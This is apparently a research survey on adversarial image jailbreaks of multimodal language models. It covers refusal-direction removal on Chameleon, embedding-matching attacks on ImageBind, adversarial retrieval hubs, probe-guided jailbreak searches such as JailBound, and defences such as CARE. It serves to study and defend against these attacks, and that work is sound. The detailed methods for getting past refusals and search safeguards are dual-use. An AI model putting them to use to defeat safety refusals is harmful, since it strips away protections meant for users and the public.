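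Chameleon assigned the adversarial images lower perplexity than ordinary ones, which is evidence against the idea that weak regions in fused models lie far from anything the model has learned to predict. An image can have low perplexity without resembling a photograph, because a sequence that repeats the same few codes is easy to predict, while a real photograph is full of detail that is hard to predict. The adversarial images could be unusual because they are too regular, and a filter that rejected very low perplexity as well as high perplexity might catch some of them.

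Perplexity is also harder to interpret for free-embedding images. It can only be computed on actual tokens, and for these images the tokens at best approximate what the model receives through the stand-in. The attack no longer works once the model receives the tokens themselves. The perplexity of mixture images that still work after passing through the real tokenizer is better evidence, because the codes that the model can predict well also produce the unwanted output.

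### Removing the refusal direction

Rando and colleagues also tried an attack that does not search for an input at all. While a language model processes a request, each layer produces vectors called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The result is often called a refusal direction, because a model tends to refuse when its activations point strongly that way. Subtracting it from Chameleon's activations produced the unwanted output for 65 of the 80 requests (81.3%). This rate is higher than that of any of the inputs, although the lead over the 57 mixture images with the stand-in is within sampling error.

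This shows that Chameleon can answer at least 65 of the requests once it stops refusing. So for many requests on which text or images failed, the model had the relevant knowledge, but the input didn't get past the refusal. The result also gives an idea of the shape of V deeper in the network. If one direction controls most refusals, the activations that lead to compliance may fill everything on one side of a threshold, and they are probably not scattered in small pockets. An input would then only need to push the activations across that threshold.

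The intervention changes activations directly, so it provides no evidence that any image or text has the same effect. A large region in the inner layers could still correspond to a thin or irregular set of input embeddings. The 81.3% result is also not evidence that the adversarial images worked by weakening this direction. Testing that would require measuring how far the activations move along the direction when the image is present. The same paper reports that Circuit Breakers, a defence trained only on text attacks, also worked against adversarial images, which would make sense if both kinds of attack relied on similar internal changes.

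### Few replications on other fused models

The paper by Rando and colleagues was still a preprint in November 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated its comparison of image and text search on another fused model with the real tokenizer in place. The only other relevant result on Chameleon comes from *IDEATOR* (2025), where combined image-and-text prompts developed on a different model succeeded in 75% of cases, but that experiment did not compare image search with text search.

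Researchers have other fused models to test. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists Emu3.5 and AnyGPT alongside Chameleon as models that convert every kind of input into tokens from the start of training. Safety research on such models has mostly addressed other problems. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) studies backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, and *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) studies how the ability to generate images affects the safety of models that also interpret them.

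*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent audit, tested 18 open models and sorted them by how deeply they combine images with text. It does not fill the gap either, because none of the models has the strict design, with one tokenizer for both and no separate image encoder, and because the tests measured wrong answers to questions about charts, documents and pictures, not refusals. On average, adapter-based models lost 97.0% of their correct answers to at least one attack, and the most deeply combined models lost 75.6%. These models are also newer, so their training may explain the improvement as well as their design does.

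One of their findings is relevant to Chameleon. A pixel attack that concentrated on the first word where the right and wrong answers differ broke 24.6% of the correct answers in the most deeply combined models after two standard pixel attacks had failed on them. The figure was 15.2% in adapter-based models. Image searches can evidently miss working attacks too, and standard ones may miss more on newer designs.

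*On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) found that text search alone did better on four speech models than small continuous changes to the audio. This is similar to the result on the unmodified Chameleon.

The closest evidence on real codebooks comes from medicine. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked four image tokenizers with changes too small to see and measured every result with the real tokenizer. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the classifier always scores the healthy image higher.

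When the attack used the gradient of a classifier that worked on images rebuilt from the codes, the AUC fell to 0.013 or less for all four tokenizers. One of them, LlamaGen VQ-16, has a single learned codebook, like Chameleon's tokenizer. A codebook therefore does not stop a search that has a usable gradient and a clear objective. Reversing a diagnosis is probably much easier than getting a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, so we cannot infer from this result how far above 47.5% a better search could go on Chameleon.

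The same study may also explain why so many mixture images survived the return to real codes. Loughzali and colleagues compared two attacks that each changed nearly all of an image's codes. One kept pushing the encoder's vectors after they crossed into a new cell, and the other stopped there. They tried both on LLaVA-Med, a medical assistant whose image encoder is one of the four tokenizers. The attack that stopped moved the vectors about half as far and left 98% of the answers correct, compared with 1% for the attack that kept pushing.

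Neighbouring image codes thus seem nearly interchangeable to the model that processes them. If this also holds for Chameleon, the real tokenizer can replace many parts of a mixture with nearby codes without undoing the attack. Words are less interchangeable, which would help explain why GBDA, which also searches over soft choices, scored zero on Zou and colleagues' exact strings once those choices were converted to real tokens. The study covered only 20 images from each of three datasets for LLaVA-Med. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked a language model through its real tokenizer, but they worked mainly on captions and questions. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on a fused model's refusals.

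## Experiments that move an image's embedding onto a chosen target

Carlini, Rando and their colleagues optimised images for the output of a language model. Other researchers optimise for an earlier stage, the embedding that an image encoder computes. On the encoders they tested, a barely visible change could almost always give an image the embedding of something unrelated, such as a sentence, another picture or a sound. This makes it doubtful that weakness is confined to particular regions, although it is only limited evidence about refusals.

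### How to match an embedding

Researchers usually run these attacks on encoders such as CLIP and ImageBind, a Meta model that handles text, images, sounds and three other kinds of input. Such an encoder maps each input to a single vector in a space shared by all the kinds of input it handles. A language model instead reads a sequence of vectors, although many adapter-based models take their image vectors from inside this type of encoder.

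Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, whatever the lengths.

Let f(x) be the embedding of an image x, and let t be the target embedding. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that makes

1 − cos(f(x + δ), t)

as small as possible, while no pixel value changes by more than a fixed limit. Gradient descent on the pixels involves no language model here, so the attacker doesn't need to know what a later model will do with the embedding.

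In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), Zhang, Jha and colleagues ran this search on ImageBind and on AudioCLIP, a similar encoder. They gave each of 100 inputs a randomly chosen label as its target, then checked whether the encoder placed the altered input nearer to that label than to any other.

| Altered input | Encoder | Similarity of natural pairs | Similarity to the target after the change | Inputs assigned the target label |
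|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | ImageBind | 0.29 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Photographs | AudioCLIP | 0.14 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Sounds | ImageBind | 0.11 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Thermal images | ImageBind | 0.08 | 0.42 | 100% |

In the image results, each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels out of 255. The sound result is for the middle of the five limits tested. The thermal test had only two labels, "person" and "street", so it was much easier than the others. With photographs, changing each pixel value by at most one level raised the similarity on ImageBind from 0.09 to 0.57 and produced the target label in 93% of cases.

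The altered inputs end up closer to their targets than a real photograph is to its own label. This is possible because training mainly rewards an encoder for placing a picture nearer to its own caption than to other captions. A similarity of 0.29 is enough if the other captions score lower, which leaves room for an altered input to score much higher.

The attack also misled models that take ImageBind embeddings as input. An image generator produced a picture of the target in 64% of cases, compared with only 42% for the right object when the embeddings were unaltered. When a text generator described altered street scenes, GPT-4o judged that about two thirds of the descriptions mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the original scenes. Zhang and colleagues also attacked Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder, with only black-box access, and changed the label of 42% of 50 images.

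Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, used the squared distance between the two embeddings instead of the angle. They matched ImageNet photographs to 992 short toxic comments and report success with every one. The altered pictures scored 43 to 47 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, meaning that pixel values typically changed by one or two levels out of 255. They could also give very different pictures the same embedding. ImageBind classified altered photographs of a stop sign, a road junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel as a speed-limit sign for 70.

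Salman and colleagues counted a match as successful if ImageBind picked the intended comment from a list, so the 100% success rate shows only that each image was nearer to its intended comment than to the others. Their similarity measurements are better evidence, because they show that the altered images were closer to their comments than the comments were to one another.

### Why almost any target is within reach

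ImageBind's image encoder takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values and returns 1,024 numbers. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the embedding changes as one pixel value changes. Salman and colleagues use the local approximation based on J to explain why their search works.

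To move the embedding by a chosen amount d, the attacker has to solve Jδ = d, which is 1,024 equations with 150,528 unknowns. Unless some rows of J are combinations of other rows, every d has a solution, and the pixels can still change in 149,504 dimensions without affecting the embedding.

The same thing happens with four pixel values and two embedding numbers. Let

```
J = |  4   2  -2   1 |
    |  2  -4   1   2 |
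```

Suppose the image has the embedding (1, 0) and the target is (0, 1), so that their cosine similarity is 0. The required movement is d = (−1, 1), and the shortest solution is

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d = (−0.08, −0.24, 0.12, 0.04)

The top row gives 4(−0.08) + 2(−0.24) − 2(0.12) + 0.04 = −1, and the bottom row gives 1 in the same way. The embedding is now (0, 1) and the similarity is 1.

The attacker can still vary the change along two dimensions without affecting the embedding. For instance, J maps (0, 5, 8, 6) to zero, so the attacker can add any multiple of it. Adding 0.01 times this vector gives (−0.08, −0.19, 0.20, 0.10), which reaches the same embedding but reduces the largest change from 0.24 to 0.20. A real encoder leaves far more of this freedom, which an attacker can use to make a change less visible. It also explains how different pictures can share an embedding.

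Counting equations explains why solutions exist, but not why they are so small. If every entry of J were a hundred times smaller, the example would still have a solution, but pixel values would have to change by up to 20, and they can only range from 0 to 1. In practice, the change to each pixel can be small because there are so many pixels. If all 150,528 values change by one level out of 255, the whole change has a length of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are about 1.4 apart, so the encoder only has to stretch the right changes by a factor of about one. Robust encoders, such as the one *RLBind* (2025) trains on pairs of clean and attacked inputs, have to reduce this stretching.

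The approximation also holds only near x. J keeps changing as the search moves toward a distant target, so the search is not guaranteed to get there. In experiments it nearly always did, which the linear argument makes unsurprising but does not prove.

Each encoder has its own J, so a change that solves the equations for one may not solve them for another. In the illusions study, images optimised on one encoder worked on a closely related one in 88% to 100% of cases, but on an encoder of a different design in at most 1%.

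### Whether "regions" is the right picture

These experiments concern I, the set of embeddings that images can reach, measured at the encoder's output. They suggest that I extends to almost any target the researchers chose, and that almost any starting image can be moved there. If so, a map of the space would not show a few dangerous regions surrounded by safe ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model gives a recording of a barking dog nearly the same embedding as a text about a classical concert. That embedding is appropriate for the text, and the fault is that the model can map the recording so close to it.

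An altered image may still be easy to detect from the position of its embedding. In a later study with the same lead author, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured average similarities on ImageBind of 0.29 between images, 0.22 between texts and 0.01 between an image and a text. Natural images and texts occupy separate parts of the space, so an image with a similarity of 0.96 to a sentence lies far from natural images.

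*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that attacks meant only to cause a misclassification, without aiming at a particular text, can push image embeddings out of the subspace spanned by the embeddings of clean texts. It proposes projecting them back into that subspace. This should do little against an image aimed at one of those texts, since its target is already in the subspace.

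The altered images are also fragile. In the illusions study, recompressing, blurring, flipping or otherwise slightly changing ordinary photographs produced embeddings with an average similarity of 0.88 to the originals. The same kinds of change to altered images gave an average of 0.37. The images that reach a given target therefore seem to fill only a thin part of the pixel space around a photograph. A random change may almost never hit the weakness, even if it is everywhere.

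Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, took advantage of this fragility by using a generative model trained on natural images to rebuild each image before ImageBind processed it. With this step, none of the pictures generated from altered images showed the attacker's target, compared with 62% without it.

That result alone is weak evidence for the defence, because JPEG compression did equally well on this measure. In the illusions study, JPEG compression also cut the attack success rate on ImageBind to 5%, but attacks designed to withstand JPEG brought it back to 88%. It is therefore more important to test the defence against an attacker who optimises through the generative model. When Akbarian and colleagues did this, most attempts ended with a similarity below 0.19, whereas attacks without the defence generally passed 0.8.

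If this result holds up, it limits the claim that any target is reachable. However, it covers only one encoder and one attack, chosen by the people who built the defence. They attribute the attack's failure partly to the generative model disrupting the gradient. Rando and colleagues got around a blocked gradient on Chameleon, so a better attack might succeed here too.

### What a matched embedding does to a language model

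An image whose embedding reaches the target may still fail to fool the language model behind the encoder. Even simpler systems differ in how close a match they need. Classification depends only on which label is nearest, whereas an image generator uses the whole vector. When Zhang and colleagues stopped their black-box search on ImageBind early, the average similarity to the target was 0.26. The resulting images fooled classification in 98% of cases, but a classifier assigned none of the pictures generated from them to the target. A longer search reached 0.37, and the generator then produced the target 38% of the time.

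A language model may not receive the matched vector. LLaVA's language model receives 576 patch vectors instead, and matching a single summary vector of 1,024 numbers leaves most of their content undetermined. A model will treat images with matched embeddings as the same only if it receives exactly the vector that was matched and the match is close enough. Salman and colleagues' claim that this holds for any model built on those embeddings is therefore too broad.

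A perfect match gives the attacker only what the target would produce. If a chat model refuses a request accompanied by one picture, it will also refuse the same request with another picture that produces exactly the same vectors. The attacker still needs a target in V, the set of embeddings that produce the unwanted output. The illusions study and *Unaligning Everything* show that I is large, but they don't show where V is, because neither tested refusals. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2024) used the same weakness against two chat models and reports high success rates.

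### Hubs

In a search system, the embedding alone can decide which items are returned, because the system stores the embeddings of many items and returns those nearest to the query's embedding. This makes it vulnerable to hubs, points close to unusually many others. Some hubs arise naturally, but an attacker can also make one.

In their study of hubs, Zhang and colleagues altered an image to move its embedding toward the average embedding of 100 captions. They added it to a collection of 5,000 images and searched the collection with 25,000 captions. The altered image was the top result for 21,136 of the captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

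A short calculation explains why one image can beat so many correct ones. Take a large number of embeddings of length 1 whose average pairwise similarity is c, and let m be their average. The squared length of m is about c, so its length is about √c. The average similarity between m and the individual embeddings is then

(average of m · qᵢ) / |m| = |m|² / |m| = |m| ≈ √c

For captions on ImageBind, c is 0.219, which gives a similarity of 0.47, close to the 0.454 that Zhang and colleagues measured. The average similarity between an image and its own caption was only 0.311, so the centre of the captions is closer to a typical caption than the correct image is. The altered image did not quite reach the centre, but its average similarity to the captions was 0.392, still above 0.311.

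The hub's advantage is smaller when the queries are also images, because images are more similar to each other than to captions. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the hub was the top result for 5.5% of image queries, although it was in the top ten for 88%.

Hubs suggest that weakness does have a location, in a more limited sense. Attackers can move an image's embedding onto almost any target, but some targets affect far more queries than others, and the centre of the caption embeddings affects a great many.

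Defenders can search for hubs by running a sample of queries and counting how often each item appears in the results. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, combined this count with other signals. They found 90% of planted hubs when they flagged 0.2% of items, and all of them when they flagged 0.4%. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, did the count for each document before adding it to the collection. With their main text encoder, they caught all the planted hubs in the main test and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary documents. They also flagged 86% of natural hubs, which are hard to distinguish from planted ones by this method.

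Evidence is mixed on whether scanning each topic separately helps detect hubs aimed at a single topic. Habler and colleagues used separate scans to find all such hubs that an overall scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma found that separate scans added nothing on any of five text encoders. They point out that text embeddings tend to lie in a narrow cone, so a vector that moves towards one topic usually moves towards the others. They expect exceptions where a topic is isolated, which may explain why the results differ.

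The hub study has examples of both situations. An image aimed at a cluster of related captions was the top result for all of them, but also for 8.6% of unrelated captions, or roughly 2,000, so an overall count should reveal it. Images aimed at captions containing a particular word were the top result for 28.6% of those captions and 0.2% of the others, or about 50. The strongest natural hub was the top result for 102 captions, so a simple count could easily miss these images.

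Counting works because a hub causes harm by being close to many queries, and a defender can measure closeness without running a language model. The defender can't tell from distances alone whether an embedding belongs to V, because that depends on how the language model's layers process it.

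## Probes that try to map the weak region from inside

Several research groups have examined the activations of the language model's layers to find out which embeddings produce the unwanted output and so belong to V. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test what those vectors encode. If a probe could separate the activations that lead to a refusal from those that lead to compliance, it would trace the border of V, and researchers would no longer depend on single points from successful attacks.

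### What a systematic search would need

A search is systematic if it meets four conditions. The researchers state what space they searched. Repeating the search on another sample of data gives roughly the same map. The map predicts failures on inputs that weren't used to make it. Finally, the researchers can estimate how much they missed.

The brute-force search on GPT-2 came close to this on a small scale. When it tried every token sequence of a given length, it missed nothing. An embedding space is far too large for that, but two independent searches can still give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose they cover the same list of requests, and one finds n₁ failures, the other finds n₂, and m failures appear in both results. Then

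total number of failures ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

If one search finds 40 failures and another finds 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. The searches found 50 different failures between them, so they probably missed about 10. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate is too low if the same requests are difficult for both searches, which is likely when both use gradients.

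### A flat boundary in every layer

In *JailBound*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed that a multimodal model has an internal boundary between inputs it represents as safe and inputs it represents as unsafe. To find it, they trained a probe on each layer where image and text information mix, 28 in the case of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

Let h be the layer's vector for an image and its accompanying text, which Song and colleagues call the fused representation. The probe computes

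P(unsafe) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until these probabilities fit the labels of the examples. The boundary contains the points where w · h + b = 0 and the probability is one half. It is always flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. The distance from a point h to it is

|w · h + b| / ||w||

where ||w|| is the length of w.

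If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (2, 1), then w · h + b = 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the probe gives a 99.3% probability of "unsafe". The length of w is 5, so the distance from h to the boundary is 5/5 = 1. Moving h by 1 straight towards the boundary takes it to (1.4, 0.2), where the probability is 50%. Moving h by (4, −3), which is five times as far, takes it to (6, −2), where the probability is still 99.3% because the movement is parallel to the boundary.

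The probability doesn't measure distance. Doubling w and b leaves the boundary and the distance unchanged but raises the probability at (2, 1) to 99.995%. Distances in an inner layer also don't convert directly into changes to pixels, and no image may exist that produces some of the points across the boundary.

Song and colleagues report 100% probe accuracy in all layers, but their appendix shows that the probes did poorly in layers 0 to 4 and became nearly perfect only in deeper ones. They then used the probes' boundaries to guide a joint search over images and text for inputs whose representations fall on the safe side.

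With white-box access, this attack had an average success rate of 94.32% on three models, and it also worked, less often, on commercial assistants. The average needs a baseline, because the same requests succeeded 53.8% of the time with no attack at all. The size of the increase varied a lot between models:

| Model | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 73.11% | 94.38% |
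| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.72% | 91.40% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57.70% | 97.19% |

The baselines are high partly because the requests come from MM-SafetyBench, which includes questions about finance and health that a model may answer without doing anything wrong. The attack clearly had an effect on requests about illegal activity, where the success rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2.94% to 82.35%. But the scoring was crude. As in some earlier studies, any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, and a harmful reply could count as a failure because it contained "however", which is on the list.

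### What perfect separation can mean

Perfect separation is easy in a space with many dimensions. A flat boundary in d dimensions can divide d + 1 points in any way, unless the points have a special arrangement, such as lying on one line. The vectors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B have 3,584 dimensions, and MM-SafetyBench has 1,719 examples. A probe trained on all of them could therefore classify every example correctly even if the labels were random.

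The poor results in the early layers are some evidence that the probes found more than this, since a probe that can fit any labels should have fitted them there too. But vectors in early layers may differ very little between inputs, which would also make them hard to separate. Accuracy on new examples would settle this, but Song and colleagues report it only over the course of training.

Even a probe that does well on new examples may detect something other than the decision to refuse. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in text-only models. Accuracy was above 98% on new requests from the same collections but often fell sharply on requests from other collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, nearly all of which it labelled harmless.

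To find the cause, the researchers rewrote harmful requests with the same grammar but harmless content, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers paraphrased the rewrites. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

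These probes evidently relied on phrasing and vocabulary. The models may still have represented harm itself, but a probe learns whichever difference is easiest to find, and collections of harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways. JailBound's probes could also have learned a difference other than harm. Song and colleagues describe the labels as the model's own judgement of safety, but every MM-SafetyBench example pairs unsafe image content with a malicious request, and it is unclear which examples supplied the safe class. If the safe examples came from elsewhere, the probes might have separated the classes by topic or image style.

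A second experiment avoids some of this problem because it uses no labels in training. Song and colleagues paired yes-or-no questions about images with both answers, then fitted a function to the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained the function to give the two answers probabilities that added up to 1, while avoiding one half for both. The probabilities were mostly near 0 for wrong answers and near 1 for right ones. This suggests that the model represents the correct answer to such questions, including ones about whether a scene is safe. It does not show that this information affects whether the model refuses.

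### Why one boundary may not be enough

Suppose that a model refuses when either of two internal signals, h₁ and h₂, exceeds 1. It then refuses at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and complies at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The line h₁ + h₂ = 1.5 separates these five points perfectly, but it wrongly predicts refusal at (0.9, 0.9) and compliance at (1.3, 0). No single line can match the model's true border, because that border has a corner.

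Real refusals may well have several such signals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in text-only models. The directions clearly differed, although those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to those for requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of them to the activations had a similar effect, making the model refuse more often, including when it shouldn't. The kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a core mechanism but not a single boundary between refusing and answering.

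JailBound does state its search space, which is the activations of particular layers for requests from one collection, but it does much less well on the other tests. Many boundaries fit perfectly separable data equally well, so it matters whether another sample would give the same one. This is easy to check. In a spatial reasoning study, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed each direction from separate halves of their data. The results agreed almost exactly, with a stability score of at least 0.9992 out of 1. Song and colleagues report no such check. They also don't test whether distance to the boundary predicts which unseen requests will fail, or estimate how many failures lie elsewhere.

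The attack's success is indirect evidence that the boundaries are related to refusal. The evidence would be stronger if Song and colleagues had compared the attack with the same search guided by a random direction, because optimising images often works without any map.

### Changing activations instead of reading them

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but later layers may ignore it. An intervention changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. If removing one direction changes the model's refusals while removing random directions of the same size does not, that direction must affect refusal in some way, because correlation with topic or phrasing could not produce this result.

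A probe may find a direction that carries information but does not control the model's behavior. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found directions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that detected harm with an AUC of up to 0.99 but did not control refusal. Zhang, Wang and their colleagues studied BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images. A probe could read spatial information from a direction in the understanding route with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively damage spatial reasoning.

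In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) used interventions to address harmful output. Their method, CARE, first looks for the layers that matter to this output and then removes harmful directions from those layers' activations.

Fu and colleagues blocked different layers and measured how often attacks succeeded. Attack success rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision, another open model. This suggests that these layers help the model refuse, because blocking layers that caused unsafe output should make attacks less successful. Fu and colleagues instead describe them as pathways for unsafe behaviour.

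Fu and colleagues then blocked parts of layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately. Blocking the feed-forward components raised attack success much more than blocking the attention components did, so the researchers made their repairs in the feed-forward components.

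The repair compares how activations vary for harmful and benign inputs. Let C_harmful and C_benign be the matrices that record this variation in every direction. The method looks for directions u that satisfy

C_harmful · u = λ · C_benign · u

A large λ means that harmful inputs vary much more than benign ones along u. If the harmful and benign variances are 9 and 1 in one direction, λ = 9, and if both are 4 in another, λ = 1. CARE would remove the first direction. If that direction is the first coordinate, (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). CARE then adds back part of a typical benign value in that direction to limit damage to ordinary answers. It does this separately for image and text activations and combines the results.

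Fu and colleagues tested what each part contributed by leaving it out. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5-VL:

| Directions removed | Images optimised for toxic output | Images optimised for compliance | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.11% | 73.18% | 20.00% | 36.29% |
| Image and text | 4.60% | 10.68% | 6.55% | 8.72% |
| Text only | 46.13% | 30.17% | 10.71% | 26.73% |
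| Image only | 15.51% | 27.45% | 14.30% | 17.46% |
| Random | 64.35% | 73.10% | 22.30% | 36.10% |

JailBreakV is another collection of harmful requests, in which most of the pressure on the model comes from the text.

For images optimised for toxic output, leaving out the visual projection raised the success rate from 4.60% to 46.13%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Together, these results are good evidence that such images depend on particular directions in the image activations, which probe accuracy alone could not show, however high.

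The pattern is less clear in the other columns. For images optimised for compliance, leaving out the text projection did nearly as much damage as leaving out the visual one, possibly because the attention components had already moved part of the image's effect to the text positions. On JailBreakV the text projection was more important, as expected.

The evidence about depth is weaker than the evidence about direction. When Fu and colleagues applied the repair to different groups of layers in Qwen2.5-VL, average attack success was 12.1% for early layers, 11.5% for middle layers and 13.8% for late ones. In LLaVA-OneVision the range was wider, from 21.7% for middle layers to 26.8% for early ones. The repair worked best in the middle layers of both models, though in Qwen2.5-VL they beat the early layers by only 0.6 points. Fu and colleagues take this pattern as confirmation that they had found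 the right place, but a repair can interrupt a harmful signal far from where it arises, because the signal passes through many layers on its way to the output.

CARE does better than JailBound on most of the four tests. Its search space is a small set of directions in specified layers. These directions also predict some unseen failures. Fu and colleagues did not derive them from MM-SafetyBench, yet removing them cut attack success on that benchmark from 36.29% to 8.72%. The benchmark was not entirely new, however, because they had used it to choose which part of the layers to repair. The evidence on repeatability is mixed. Both models show a similar pattern, but two tables report different results for LLaVA-OneVision, 8.46% and 15.12%, under what appears to be the same condition.

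CARE provides no estimate of what it missed. The remaining 4.60% is the success rate of one known kind of attack, and another kind might rely on directions that the researchers never removed. The repair also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, by 5.73%.

### A weak warning signal in the image

In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that an image can weaken the signal that normally leads to a refusal. They measured the cosine similarity between image tokens in Qwen2-VL and the embeddings of words for unsafe subjects. The similarity was lower when the model complied than when it refused, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

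Their intervention adds the embeddings of relevant unsafe words to the image tokens that already resemble them most. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the tokens was enough to reduce attack success. Changing more added little safety and made the model worse at perceiving images. If this is right, an image can enter V because its embedding lacks a warning signal, even if the embedding contains nothing unusual.

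The main results cover pictures of written text and generated pictures, not optimised images. Some also look suspiciously regular. For DeepSeek-VL, the defence cuts the attack success rate to about 15.3% of its original value in category after category, even where the original rates differ by a factor of 20. Separate measurements would almost certainly vary more than this, so the figures are weak support for the explanation. The method has a clear search space, the similarity between image tokens and a chosen list of words, but it can't detect a danger if the list has no suitable word for it.

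### No refusal direction from images

Rando and colleagues computed the refusal direction they removed from Chameleon's activations as the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless text requests. They tried the same method on image inputs but could not identify a direction. They mention this only in a footnote, without further measurements, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tried.

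One possible reason is that images have little influence on refusals. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports this for the models it studied. To isolate an effect, its method had to compare activations for different images separately from the text. If harmful and harmless images differ little compared with the ordinary variation between images, the averages will contain little usable information about refusal.

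The method could also fail when images have a strong effect. Suppose harmful images move activations to +3 or −3 along some direction, equally often, while benign images move them to +1 or −1. Both averages are 0, so subtracting one from the other gives 0. But the variances are 9 and 1, so CARE's calculation would pick out this direction. This may be why Fu and colleagues found useful directions in image activations and Rando and colleagues did not, although the two groups also studied different models.

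The spatial reasoning study by Zhang and colleagues, which used Chameleon itself, suggests another explanation. In the 7B model, the direction separating image tokens from text tokens was nearly at right angles to the one separating spatial tasks from logical ones, with an absolute cosine below 0.04. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, so these two were close to unrelated. Yet removing either one could damage spatial reasoning. Knowing how a model separates images from text may therefore reveal little about how it separates tasks, and the same could be true of refusals.

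In the larger Chameleon-30B, the result depended on how the researchers computed the image–text direction. A direction taken from the embedding table or from artificial image tokens had no causal effect in any of 19 tests. But when they ran real images through Chameleon's own tokenizer and recomputed the direction from complete sequences, removing it strongly impaired spatial reasoning. So researchers can fail to find a direction because of the inputs they use. This makes the null result of Rando and colleagues less surprising but doesn't explain it, because the later study did not examine refusals.

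Images can also affect refusals along a direction found using text. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computed the direction from refusal to compliance using text alone, then measured how activations moved when a harmless image was added to the same prompt. The movement had a positive cosine with the text direction in all 15 configurations tested. This shows that the movement was partly towards compliance, but not how large that part was. If it was small, a map drawn from text would miss most of the image's effect on the activations.

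## Whether different models share weak regions

A successful adversarial image proves that one model has a weak region. The finding is general only if other models share that region. Shared regions also matter for security, because an attacker could prepare an image on an open model and use it on a commercial one. Researchers usually test for them by checking whether an input optimised on one model transfers to others.

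An adversarial image that works on two models is good evidence that they share a weakness. When an image made for one model fails on another, the second model may have no weak region for that request, or it may have one that the image doesn't reach.

### Images that worked on one model only

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open adapter-based models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite whose models differ in image encoder, language model or training data. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, graded the replies. A reply scored well only if it was harmful and useful to someone with harmful aims, so nonsense did not count. The researchers also compared each optimised image with its unoptimised starting image.

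They first optimised images on 30 of the models, one model at a time. Every image worked across many requests on the model it was optimised on, but had little or no effect on any other. It made no difference whether two models had the same image encoder or the same language model.

In text attacks and attacks on image classifiers, inputs optimised on several models at once often transfer better to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore formed three groups of eight models and optimised one image for each group. Each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

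Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that eight models barely constrain the image. The researchers give the number of possible images as one explanation. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 brightness values with 256 levels each, or about 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, compared with roughly 10¹⁰⁰ for a text attack of 20 tokens. With so many possible images, a search may find one that exploits a different weakness in each of the eight models rather than a weakness they share.

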